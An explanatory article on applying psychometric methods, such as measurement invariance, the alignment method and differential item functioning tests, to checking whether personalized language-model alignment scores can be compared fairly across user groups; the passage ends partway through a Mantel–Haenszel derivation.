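# Testing whether personalized alignment works equally well across user groups

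## Personalized models and how their adherence to preferences is scored

Personalized alignment means making a language model's behaviour fit the preferences or values of the particular user it serves. For example, two people may ask the same question, but one wants a patient, page-long explanation and the other has asked for short, blunt answers. Researchers compute an adherence score to measure how closely a model's responses follow a user's preferences, and they usually average it over many users.

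Suppose a model's average score is 73% with users in one country and 62% with users in another. The model may well serve people in the second country worse, but the test may also have been harder for it to pass with those users, or they may have understood a question about their preferences differently. Psychometricians, who study how to measure things like ability and personality, have dealt with the same problem in exams and questionnaires for decades. Their methods also apply to adherence scores, as long as it is clear what goes into such a score.

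Pluralistic alignment, a related field, deals with how a model handles disagreement across a whole population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish it from personalized alignment because a model can succeed at one without succeeding at the other. For example, a model can reproduce a population's average opinion and still give a particular user an unsuitable answer.

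### How a model comes to fit its user

In ordinary alignment, developers train a model to maximize a reward r(x, y), which measures how well response y answers prompt x. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) add the user u to the reward, making it r(x, y, u), and look for the behaviour with the highest expected reward for each user separately. The same reply can then have a high reward for a user who wants blunt answers and a low one for a user who doesn't.

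The easiest way to supply u is to put it in the prompt, either as a profile the user wrote or as a memory, which consists of notes that software extracts from earlier chats. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) splits the memory route into three steps: extract attributes of the user, select the ones that matter for the present prompt, and write a response that uses them. For the blunt-answer user, the system has to detect that she keeps asking for shorter replies, record the preference, determine that it applies to today's question about a lease, and then write less. Human annotators judged about 20% of the stored attributes relevant to a given prompt, while five language models marked 40 to 60% as relevant. A system can also infer too much from a chat, such as concluding from one translation request that someone is learning French.

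Retrieval uses examples instead of descriptions. The system searches a store of past choices made by the user or by similar people and gives the model a few of them, such as a choice of a concise reply over a wordy one.

Developers can also change the model itself. Some keep a small set of parameters for each user. Others train one model that takes a description of the user as an extra input. A reward model, which is trained on human choices to score responses by preference, can take the same input. Individual users rarely leave enough feedback for these methods, so developers often group people who seem alike, as Xie and colleagues explain. A user whose tastes are unusual for her group may then get responses that fit the group's preferences instead of her own.

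### From paired choices to numbers

Much of the raw material consists of paired choices: a person sees responses A and B and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model turns a pile of such choices into scores. If a and b are the rewards of the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

or, rearranged,

log [ P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A) ] = a − b

The left-hand side of the rearranged equation is the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. Zero logits means a 50% chance, one logit about 73%, and two about 88%. If the blunt-answer user picks the short reply over the long one three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the short reply scores 1.1 logits higher. Public leaderboards often rescale logits so that a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. *DSArena* (2026) ranks models as data-science assistants by human votes, and its leader is 133 points ahead of the runner-up,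 which means odds of about 2.15 to 1.

Training a reward model this way amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which warns against treating the rewards as absolute measurements. This matters a good deal when comparing users. The scale has no natural zero, because adding five to the reward of every response leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Its unit also varies between users, because the gaps between rewards are smaller for a user who chooses erratically than for one who chooses consistently. If the formula is fitted separately to two users, a reward of 3 for one and 2 for the other can't be used to tell which user the model serves better.

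*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that a single number captures a preference and that it doesn't matter who is choosing. Personalization drops the second assumption. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal replies and another who prefers casual ones. If all users share one reward, these preferences cancel out, and the model learns that the two styles are about equally good.

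The natural remedy is to fit the formula separately for each user, but this needs more data than most users provide. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) did this for 115 people who had each cast at least 25 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the replies of two models. The rank correlation between a person's own ranking of models and the overall ranking averaged 0.04. With Elo, a rating system from chess, the average correlation from the same votes was 0.43. A person who casts a few dozen votes across about twenty models never compares most pairs of them, so some of the difference between personal and overall rankings is probably noise rather than taste.

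### Four ways of scoring adherence

One of the 2,830 test cases in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The case includes a profile drawn from the same user's earlier posts and five things this user would want an answer to cover, among them communication with the supervisor and the effect on productivity. Each of these five is a criterion, one scored element of an evaluation, which psychometricians would call an item. The case also includes two responses by the same language model, one chosen and one rejected. The prompt for the chosen response listed the criteria as things to cover, while the prompt for the rejected one listed them as things to avoid. The chosen response recommends a frank conversation with the supervisor and a change of method, and the rejected one offers sensible advice about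 the research topic but leaves the supervisor out.

**Accuracy** is how often a reward model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%, the best model reached 75.94% in its best subject area, and a model given the user's criteria reached 98 to 99%. In the main experiment, the reward models were not given the user's profile, because raw profiles made standard reward models perform worse, so the 75.94% should not be read as a measure of how well current models understand individual users. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance accuracy to an overlap between personal criteria and general good sense. Their human raters also found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful overall (4.30 against 4.97 out of 5 in one subject area), although the gap on the personal criteria was far larger (1.49 against 4.93). Accuracy could therefore be high for a group simply because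 its members want what most people want.

Another approach gives the criteria to a **judge**, a language model that scores another model's responses. For the user who wants blunt answers, the criteria might be "stays under 60 words" and "states the verdict without softening it". Ma and colleagues use a judge in a follow-up test, with 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) mostly have the judge give 0 or 1 in *AlpsBench*, whose cases come from real chat histories. On tasks that require using what is known about the user, the judge agreed with human experts in 83% of cases. The judge prompt in *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) uses a scale of 1 to 5 and separates awareness of a preference from alignment with it. That separation seems useful because a reply that opens with "Since you like short answers" and runs to three paragraphs shows awareness of the preference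 but doesn't follow it.

**Win rate** is how often a personalized response beats another response, typically a generic one. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, designed a version with a known baseline. They simulate users who write in a certain style and randomly choose which response style each kind of user wants, so enthusiastic writers may want persuasive replies in one run and dislike them in the next. Stereotypes therefore don't help, and a model that ignores the user wins exactly half the time on average. Their best method won 1.79 times for every loss. In less controlled settings, win rates depend on how well the generic response already suits the user. Default answers tend to be long and polite, so personalization can improve them a lot for someone who wants short, blunt ones. A user who likes the default will see mostly ties, so a low win rate for her doesn't indicate that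 the model serves her badly.

The last measure is the **user's own rating**. It comes closest to showing whether a response suits the user, but it is expensive to collect, and people use rating scales differently. It is not clear that other judges are good substitutes. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language-model judges tried to predict whether users had been satisfied with personalized research reports, and did no better than always guessing the more common answer. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators compare personalized responses with generic ones. The annotators rated the personalized response no better in 54.6% of cases, while language-model judges rated the personalized responses more favorably. But the annotators were not the people the responses were written for, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ideally those people would do the judging.

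### Where a gap between groups can enter

Every type of score depends on four things: the user who sets the target, the criterion, the model, and the scorer. When psychometricians compare two groups, they call the baseline the reference group and the other the focal group. Suppose the reference group is the users in the country with 73%, the focal group is the users in the country with 62%, and everyone in both groups has asked for blunt, short answers.

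The gap between groups may arise because users mean different things by the same preference. For example, most people in the reference group could use "blunt" to mean "skip the pleasantries", while most people in the focal group use it to mean "tell me if my plan is bad". A model that drops the pleasantries for everybody would then give only the reference group what it meant.

A difference in scores between user groups may also come from the scoring criterion. A 60-word limit is harder to meet in a language that needs more words for the same content. *MTPA* (Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos, 2025) describes a less obvious case, from a standard truthfulness test run with profiles of real survey respondents in the prompts. One question was what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff. With a Kenyan profile, the model might reply that nothing in particular would happen. The researchers suspect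 that such questions are sensitive to cultural perspective.

A gap in scores between groups can arise because the model treats them differently, such as by padding its answers with reassurance when the user seems to come from the focal country. The judge can also cause a gap if it rates the same curt sentence as frank in one group's conversations and rude in the other's.

Ideally, the test would compare groups on true adherence, the unobserved quality that the adherence score is meant to measure. A real difference between groups in true adherence is called impact. The padding model is a clear case of impact, while the word limit and the uneven judge are faults of the test. The two meanings of "blunt" are harder to classify, because it depends on whether true adherence means following the user's words or what she meant by them.

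Adherence scores alone cannot show whether a gap between groups comes from the model or the judge. On the logit scale, the reference group's 73% is 1.0 and the focal group's 62% is 0.5. This gap would appear if the model served both groups equally well but the judge was half a logit stricter with the focal group, or if the judge treated both groups equally but the model was half a logit worse for the focal group. If the model was half a logit worse for the focal group and the judge was half a logit more lenient with it, both groups would score 73% and the scores would hide the model's failure. Measurement invariance, which means that scores do not depend on the group when true adherence is equal, would rule out the cases in which the judge treats the groups differently.

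### Why validity comes before comparison

All this assumes that the score measures adherence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures what it is intended to measure, and there is reason to doubt that personalization scores do. Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. A judge rating personalization gave its responses 1.78 on average, against 0.81 for generic ones, so some of what the judge counted was the appearance of familiarity. For personalized writing, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared three metrics from different research traditions. Their results diverged, and one metric passed validation tests that the other two failed.

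Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI poses the same kind of measurement problem that social scientists have long had with democracy, ideology and other concepts that nobody can observe directly and that people disagree about. They distinguish four levels. In the running example, the background concept is everything people might understand by a blunt answer. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as "gives the verdict in the opening sentence and does not hedge it". The instrument is the judge with its prompt and scoring rule, and the measurement is the resulting number. Separating the levels makes it clear what a dispute is about. For example, a user who objects that bluntness has nothing to do with the opening sentence is disputing the definition, so a better judge would not resolve her objection.

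For group comparisons, the most important part of the argument is that an instrument valid enough for one population may not be valid enough for another. Wallach and colleagues therefore want validity re-examined whenever an instrument is used in a new context. On this view, researchers who have checked a judge only against human ratings from the reference group do not yet have grounds to trust it for the focal group.

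Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, turn this into a condition for comparing any two numbers. It must make sense to compare the underlying quantities, and the numbers must be valid measurements of them. In their example, 65% of patients in a medical trial survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the first figure is survival after two years and the second is survival after three, the comparison is worthless, however many patients are recruited. An adherence gap has the same defect if the score reflects missing pleasantries in one group and frank criticism in the other, and a narrow confidence interval would only make the mistake look more reliable.

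Wallach and colleagues ask only for sufficient validity, since a measure of something as vague as preference-following may never be fully valid. Some errors distort a comparison between groups less than others. If a judge scores everyone half a logit too high, both groups' levels are wrong, but the difference between them in logits is unchanged. Errors that differ by group do distort the comparison, and detecting them takes evidence beyond the two groups' averages.

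## Measurement invariance and whether scores can be compared

The psychologist William Meredith gave measurement invariance its standard definition in 1993. With X for the score, ξ for true adherence and g for the user's group, it requires that

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level y of true adherence and every group. F is the distribution function, which gives the chance that a score lies at or below a certain value. In words, someone who already knows how well a response followed the user's preferences learns nothing more about its likely score from the user's group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use this definition to object to giving language models personality tests that psychologists designed for people. They regard invariance as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations, a view that several methodologists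 dispute.

An invariant test makes scores comparable across groups, but the groups may still score differently. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, warn against confusing invariance with equal scores. If a model serves the focal group worse, an invariant test should give the model lower scores for that group.

### A false gap and a hidden failure

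In practice, researchers usually replace the general definition with a linear model of each criterion:

score = intercept + loading × true adherence + error

The loading is how many points the score rises when true adherence rises by one unit. The intercept is the part of the score that doesn't depend on true adherence, so an easy criterion or a generous judge raises it. The error is random and averages zero.

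Suppose a judge scores a bluntness criterion from 0 to 10, with a loading of 1 in both groups. The model serves both groups equally well, with a true adherence of 5, but the judge tends to mistake the focal group's blunt phrasing for rudeness. The intercept is 2.0 for the reference group and 1.2 for the focal group, so the average scores are 7.0 and 6.2, and the 0.8 gap comes entirely from the judge.

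Now suppose true adherence is 5.0 in the reference group and 4.2 in the focal group, while the intercepts are 2.0 and 2.8. Both groups score 7.0. The model serves the focal group worse, but the scores don't show it because the judge is more lenient with that group. A developer who investigates only visible gaps would spend time on the first case and miss this one.

Unequal loadings distort comparisons of how much each group gained from an update. If the loading is 1 for the reference group and 0.5 for the focal group, an update that raises true adherence by two points in both groups raises scores by two points in the reference group but only one in the focal group. The focal group then seems to have gained half as much as it really did.

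### Four levels of invariance

Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before. The table follows the summary by Leitgöb and colleagues.

| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria measure which quality | Nothing yet |
| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings | Relationships with other variables |
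| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | Relationships and average true adherence |
| Strict | Also the variance of the errors | The same as for scalar |

Configural invariance would fail if omitting pleasantries and giving frank criticism both reflected bluntness in one group but were unrelated in the other. It also requires all groups to have criteria in common. The benchmark by Ma and colleagues gives each user a separate list of criteria, so researchers would have to find criteria that many users share before they could test its scores for invariance.

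With metric invariance, researchers can compare slopes across groups, such as how much adherence rises with each additional preference the system has stored, but they can't yet compare averages. Both examples above have equal loadings, so they would pass a test of metric invariance even though their averages are misleading. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which means the intercepts must also be equal, and in both examples they are not.

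Most applied studies don't test strict invariance because, as Leitgöb and colleagues explain, it has no direct consequences for comparing the underlying averages. Skipping the test is risky for adherence scores, since many judges give only a pass or a fail. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance isn't enough to compare groups on pass/fail items. For example, suppose a response passes if its quality plus a normally distributed random error exceeds a threshold, and the quality of every response in both groups is one point above that threshold. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the reference group, 84% of its responses pass. If the judge is less consistent with the focal group and the standard deviation there is 2, only 69% pass. The pass rates differ by 15 percentage points even though true adherence, loading and threshold are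 the same in both groups.

Comparing individual users is harder than comparing group averages. In *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, Sočan finds that even when scalar invariance holds, people from different groups with the same total score may have different expected levels of the underlying trait. Any single score contains some random error, so the best estimate of a user's true adherence lies between her score and her group's average. With a reliability of 0.8, the estimate is 80% of the score plus 20% of the group average. Two users who both score 7 then have expected values of 6.8 and 6.4 if their groups average 6 and 4. So even with a test that compares group averages correctly, a developer can't find the individuals a model serves worst just by sorting everyone by score.

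### How researchers test for it

Nobody can observe true adherence directly, so the test relies on how true adherence affects the scores. Under the linear model, the covariance between two criteria (how much their scores rise and fall together) is the product of their loadings and the variance of true adherence. The average score on a criterion is its intercept plus its loading times the group's average true adherence. Multi-group confirmatory factor analysis uses these covariances and averages to estimate the loadings and intercepts for all groups at once.

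The researcher begins with a configural model, in which each group has its own loadings and intercepts. If it fits the data acceptably, the researcher constrains the loadings to be equal across groups, and then the intercepts as well. Each constraint makes the fit somewhat worse. A large drop in fit suggests that the constrained parameters differ between groups. If the drop is small, the same values can probably be used for every group.

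The largest acceptable drop in fit is partly a matter of convention. The original test compared the chi-square statistics of successive models, but with large samples it rejects invariance over trivial differences. Researchers now rely more on the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 for a good model. Under the usual rule, it may fall by no more than about 0.01 at each step. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* lists two more rules. RMSEA, which measures misfit relative to the complexity of the model, may rise by up to 0.015. SRMR, the typical discrepancy between observed and predicted correlations, may rise by up to 0.030 at the metric step and 0.010 at the scalar step. The same article notes that there is no consensus on the best index or cutoff. *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale*, with 543 respondents,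 allows the CFI to fall by 0.02. A questionnaire whose CFI falls by 0.015 would therefore fail under the usual rule but pass under the French one.

A more serious limitation, which no choice of cutoff can fix, is that the scalar test can only detect a criterion that is out of line with the others. Suppose the loadings are all 1 and the judge deducts 0.8 from the focal group on every criterion. The factor model can reproduce these scores perfectly with equal intercepts and a true adherence that is 0.8 lower in the focal group, so the judge's bias passes the test and appears as a real difference. A judge that is biased against a group's way of writing may well mark it down on every criterion, and detecting this requires evidence from outside the scores, such as ratings by members of the group.

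### Partial invariance and the alignment method

Full scalar invariance is rare in cross-national surveys, so researchers often settle for partial invariance. They look for the criteria that cause the misfit, let the parameters of those criteria differ between groups, and keep the rest equal. A common rule is that two criteria with equal loadings and intercepts are enough to compare averages. Leitgöb and colleagues cite studies that found two insufficient, and a later, more detailed simulation study that found two sufficient under various conditions.

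Suppose five criteria all have a loading of 1, and the focal group scores 0.5 lower than the reference group on four of them and 1.3 lower on the fifth, bluntness. An analyst who keeps the intercepts of the first four equal across groups will conclude that the model serves the focal group 0.5 worse and that the bluntness criterion is a further 0.8 harder for that group. But the same scores would arise if the model served the focal group 1.3 worse and the other four criteria were each 0.8 too lenient with it. The averages fit both explanations equally well, so the analyst has to assume that most criteria work properly or have some independent reason to trust particular ones.

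The alignment method, a statistical technique unrelated to AI alignment, applies that assumption automatically. It starts from the configural model, where the averages and variances of true adherence can take any values without changing the fit, because the intercepts and loadings can compensate. The method then selects the values that make as few parameters as possible differ between groups. In the usual version, the penalty for a difference is roughly the square root of its size, so one large difference gets a smaller penalty than several moderate ones. For the five criteria, the first explanation has one difference of 0.8 and a penalty of about 0.9. The second has four such differences and a penalty of about 3.6, so the method selects the first.

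Leitgöb and colleagues explain that alignment recovers the true pattern of differences between groups when that pattern is also the simplest description of the data, and that it can do so even if half the parameters differ. When a simpler description exists, alignment produces that one instead. For example, if a judge was too lenient with the focal group on four criteria out of five, alignment would flag the one sound criterion as faulty. A rule of thumb is to trust alignment if fewer than 20% of the parameters differ between groups, but that percentage does not really determine whether the result is correct.

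Another technique, Bayesian approximate invariance, assumes that every parameter differs slightly between groups. It gives each difference a prior distribution centred on zero with a small variance, such as 0.01, which pulls the groups' parameters toward each other without making them identical. This suits comparisons of many groups whose small differences cancel out. It works poorly when a single difference is large, because the pull toward the average makes that difference look smaller than it is and distorts the estimates for the other criteria.

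### Two questionnaires about AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these tests to questionnaires in which people rate AI systems. The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale has ten statements, such as "The system considered my mental state", which people rate on a slider from 0 to 100. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese translation and compares 200 Chinese respondents with 200 respondents to the English version. Each person watched a video of one of four systems. A robot that accompanies a game and a voice assistant for work behaved empathically, while a game app and an office app did not.

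The translation passed the usual tests. The CFI was 0.974 for the configural model, fell by 0.003 when the loadings were constrained to be equal, and fell by another 0.007 when the intercepts were too. The changes in RMSEA and SRMR were also within the limits, although RMSEA itself was slightly above the recommended 0.08 in all three models and reached 0.086. By the older chi-square test, however, both steps would have failed, with p-values of about 0.03 and below 0.001. The objection that chi-square detects trivial differences in large samples has less force than usual here, with only four hundred respondents. The questionnaire's two subscales, emotional responsiveness and understanding and trust, also correlated more strongly in the Chinese sample (0.94) than in the English one (0.85), so the Chinese respondents seem to have formed something closer to a single overall impression.

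Passing an invariance test doesn't settle whether scores can be compared. The two language groups gave the empathic systems similar ratings, but the Chinese respondents rated the non-empathic ones far higher, with medians differing by up to 52 points on emotional responsiveness. Schmidmaier and colleagues offer three explanations. Chinese respondents may avoid the bottom end of a scale, as earlier research has found. The gap may reflect who signed up, since the samples came from different recruitment companies. Or people in the two cultures may interpret a lack of empathy differently. The first explanation would be a measurement problem that the invariance test was unlikely to detect, because if people avoid low ratings on all ten statements, the factor model treats most of the shift as higher perceived empathy. Schmidmaier and colleagues sensibly describe the gap as an upper bound on the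 cultural difference.

The Perceived Value Alignment Scale is closer to personalized alignment, because it measures whether a system understood what mattered to the user and acted on it. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) reduced 1,429 questionnaire items to 13. Eight measure value understanding, such as whether the system "knows why I prefer a certain action", and five measure value manifestation, such as whether it "led me away from what I wanted". The scale can distinguish between systems. People rated a travel assistant that planned a trip to the right London much higher on value manifestation than one that planned a trip to London, Ontario.

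Hegemann and colleagues studied only English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom. They report no invariance test and call for validation in more cultures. The scale was built to compare systems rated by similar people, and it supports that use, but there is no evidence yet that it supports comparisons between groups of users.

The wording of the items could distort comparisons between groups. All eight statements about understanding are positive, so agreeing raises the score, while all five about manifestation are negative, so agreeing lowers it. If members of one group agree more readily and rate every statement half a point higher, their understanding score rises by half a point and their manifestation score falls by half a point. The system would then appear to understand these users but fail to act on that understanding, a pattern that Hegemann and colleagues suggest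 reading as a lack of capability or permissions. The overall score, which averages the two parts, wouldn't change. An invariance test on the 13 items might not detect the problem, because the shift is uniform within each part. Mixing positive and negative statements in both parts would make it much easier to detect.

### Does comparison require invariance?

Critics have objected to every part of the usual argument for requiring invariance. Its premise is that several criteria reflect one underlying quality. Under this argument, if a factor model finds different loadings or intercepts in two groups, the criteria work differently in those groups, so a difference in average scores can't be trusted as a difference in the quality.

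The most prominent criticism of requiring measurement invariance comes from researchers who compare values across countries. In *Non-invariance?* (2023, first published online in 2021), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues call non-invariance an overstated problem. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2023) that several key arguments in *Non-invariance?* are conceptually and statistically incorrect.

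Researchers disagree about whether there is an underlying quality at all. In a reflective measure, the quality causes the answers, as a fever causes both a hot forehead and a high thermometer reading. In a formative measure, the items make up the quality, as rent, food and travel make up household spending, so its parts need not rise and fall together. Welzel favours the formative view for values. In a reply published in Rudnev's *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel defends "compositional substitutability", the idea that similar totals can be equivalent even if they come from very different mixes of items. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical justification for the formative view and ignores the difficulty of validating formative measures.

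The formative view is plausible for adherence scores. A user may want short answers, metric units and no flattery, and a model can easily follow two of these preferences and miss the third. Adherence can reasonably be defined as the share of her preferences that the model followed. This definition doesn't require the three to correlate, so a badly fitting factor model is no evidence against the score. But an uneven judge is still a problem under the formative view. If the judge detects flattery in one group's language and misses it in the other's, the groups' totals are not comparable. Researchers would have to check each criterion separately.

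Researchers also disagree about what a failed invariance test means. Welzel and colleagues argue that much non-invariance arises because scales have a fixed top and bottom, so it doesn't show conclusively whether people understand the items differently. This effect is real, and it is strong for pass/fail criteria. One extra logit of quality raises a model's pass rate from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%. A linear factor model will therefore find a much lower loading in the group with the higher pass rate, even though the criterion and the judge work identically in both groups.

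Meuleman and colleagues answer that factor models for ordered categories exist and allow for the ends of the scale. This seems correct but incomplete. If an analyst fits a linear model to pass/fail scores and finds unequal loadings, the result probably reflects the model more than the groups, and the analyst should fit a suitable model before drawing conclusions. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) responded in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. They mainly criticize the mainstream version of the method. Showing that non-invariance can appear when there is no real measurement problem doesn't show that there is never a problem, however, and it gives no reason to think that the averages are comparable.

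For that, Welzel and colleagues rely on external evidence. They argue that a scale works well enough across cultures, whether or not it is invariant, if it correlates with other variables as theory predicts. An equivalent check for adherence scores would be whether users with higher scores return more often or complain less. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2023) uses simulations and World Values Survey data to show that such correlations can look as expected while the scores are systematically biased. This could happen in the first worked example, where the judge scored everyone in the focal group 0.8 points too low. Subtracting a constant from a group's scores doesn't change how they correlate with anything within the group, so users with higher scores would still return more often in both groups, even though the gap between the groups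 would be false. Meuleman and colleagues add that comparing such correlations across groups itself assumes comparable measurement, so it can't replace a test of that assumption.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, make a different argument that doesn't depend on a theory of values. They argue that when invariance fails, the difference between groups is unavoidably ambiguous, and researchers resolve the ambiguity by choosing a definition. In the example with five criteria, partial invariance and alignment put the focal group 0.5 behind. If all five criteria are equally noisy, a model that forces the intercepts to be equal, although they aren't, would put the group about 0.66 behind, which is the average over the criteria. Robitzsch and Lüdtke see no grounds for preferring partial invariance to its alternatives,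 and they defend even the deliberately wrong model with equal parameters.

Whether 0.5 or 0.66 is the better answer depends on why bluntness differs between the groups. If the model really is worse at being blunt with the focal group, bluntness belongs in the comparison. Dropping it, as partial invariance would, treats a real failure as a fault of the test and understates how badly the model serves those users. If the judge misreads blunt sentences from the focal group, including bluntness is a mistake and 0.5 is correct. So Robitzsch and Lüdtke are right that a comparison can be meaningful without invariance, but it still needs an explanation for the criteria that deviate, and the factor model can't supply one.

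The practical effect of these choices varies. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalysed a survey of how trustworthy 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions consider scientists. Metric invariance held, but scalar invariance did not. A partial-invariance model failed to produce a solution, and alignment produced an acceptable one for only two of the four parts of the questionnaire. Scores from those two parts gave nearly the same overall ranking as the original scores, with a correlation of 0.971, but 62 of the 68 countries and regions changed rank, typically by three positions and in one case by 15. A negative association between trustworthiness and science-related populism also disappeared.

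Most of this change came from dropping half the questionnaire rather than from non-invariance. Yang and Ma also ranked the countries by the two remaining parts without aligning them, and that ranking differed from the original in 62 places. Aligning the two parts then moved 36 countries, typically by a single position, and made no significant difference to the association with populism. For adherence scores too, the choice of criteria may well matter more than the statistical correction, since a developer who drops the criteria that work differently in one group also changes what counts as following a user's preferences.

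## Differential item functioning and the choice of comparison items

Before dropping a criterion, a developer needs to know whether it works differently for some users. A criterion shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is easier to pass for one group than for another at equal true adherence. Researchers test a whole set of criteria for invariance at once, but they usually test for DIF one criterion at a time.

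DIF differs from impact because it is defined at equal true adherence. Suppose fewer responses pass a bluntness criterion in the focal group. This is impact if the model generally follows those users' preferences less well. The criterion has DIF if the focal group's pass rate is lower even among responses that follow their users' preferences equally well.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

Let p be the chance that a response passes the criterion and θ its true adherence. G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. Then

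log [ p / (1 − p) ] = aθ + d + G(δ + γθ)

The intercept d determines how easy the criterion is. The discrimination a, which corresponds to the loading in a factor model, determines how steeply the pass rate rises with true adherence. The parameters δ and γ describe DIF. If both are zero, the criterion works the same way in both groups.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, call DIF uniform if δ is nonzero and γ is zero. The criterion is then harder or easier for the focal group by the same number of logits at every level of true adherence. With a = 1, d = 0 and δ = −0.7, a response with θ = 0 passes 50% of the time in the reference group and 33% of the time in the focal group. At θ = 2 the figures are 88% and 79%, a smaller gap in percentage points although the gap in logits is still 0.7.

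If γ differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform. With δ = 0 and γ = −0.5, a good response (θ = 2) passes 88% of the time in the reference group and 73% in the focal group, while a bad one (θ = −2) passes 12% and 27%. A judge that distinguishes good responses from bad ones less accurately in the focal group's conversations would produce this pattern, and the two groups' overall pass rates could still be identical.

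Impact doesn't appear in δ or γ, because it is a difference in how θ is distributed in the two groups. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for biology educators, shows that total scores can be a poor guide to DIF. On a 20-question physiology test, men averaged 12.70 and women 11.92, but three different methods found no question with DIF. The tutorial concludes that the gap reflects a real difference in understanding. That conclusion is a little too confident, because only 246 men took the test and moderate DIF is hard to detect in a sample that small. The tutorial also simulates 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose total scores have the same distribution, and all three methods correctly flag two of the 20 questions for DIF.

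### A model and its user as the test-taker

In personalized alignment, the test-taker is not a single student, as in an exam, but a model paired with a user, because how well a model follows preferences depends on whose preferences they are. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025) shows that one model can give markedly different answers to the same question in two users' chat sessions. θ describes how well the model follows that particular user's preferences, so a low θ may mean that the model is weak or that the user is hard to satisfy.

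DIF tests assume that test-takers are independent of each other, but five conversations between the same model and the same user tend to go well or badly together. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey research. If each user contributes n results with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is larger than for independent results by a factor of

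1 + ρ(n − 1)

For 165 users with five conversations each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 825 results carry about as much information as 275 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to estimate the correction from the data with clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly results from the same cluster vary together.

The right sample also depends on the question. A developer checking one product can treat the model as fixed and needs many users. A researcher who wants to know whether a criterion has DIF for language models in general needs many models too, because adding users of one model provides evidence about only that model. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that repeated queries to a model may reduce noise but add no independent respondents.

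Independent models are scarce. *GYROval* reports that with panels of 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8 to 12%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. Treating each model as a cluster doesn't solve this, because the clusters are related.

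### The Mantel–Haenszel test

Nobody can observe true adherence directly, so a DIF test needs a substitute. The Mantel–Haenszel test uses the number of other criteria each response passes. The analyst sorts responses into strata with similar counts and compares the two user groups within each stratum.

In this constructed example, 200 users from the reference group and 625 from the focal group have one conversation each, and a judge scores every response on bluntness and several other criteria. The table shows the results for bluntness.

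| Score on the other criteria | Reference: pass | Reference: fail | Focal: pass | Focal: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 350 | 175 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 375 | 250 |

Both groups pass 60% of the time overall, but the focal group passes less often in each stratum, at 25% versus 40% in the low stratum and 67% versus 80% in the high stratum. The totals match only because 84% of the focal users are in the high stratum, compared with half of the reference users, so a developer who looked only at the totals would miss the difference. The model apparently does better with the focal group on the other criteria, but the bluntness criterion is harder for that group, which cancels out the advantage.

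To summarize the strata, let A and B be the reference group's passes and fails in a stratum, C and D the focal group's passes and fails, and N the number of responses. The common odds ratio is

α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

which here is (15 + 22.4) / (7.5 + 11.2) = 2.0. Among responses with similar scores on the other criteria, the odds of passing are twice as high in the reference group.

The significance test compares the reference group's passes with the number E that one would expect in each stratum if the group made no difference. With V for the variance of that number,

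χ² = (|ΣA − ΣE| − 0.5)² / ΣV

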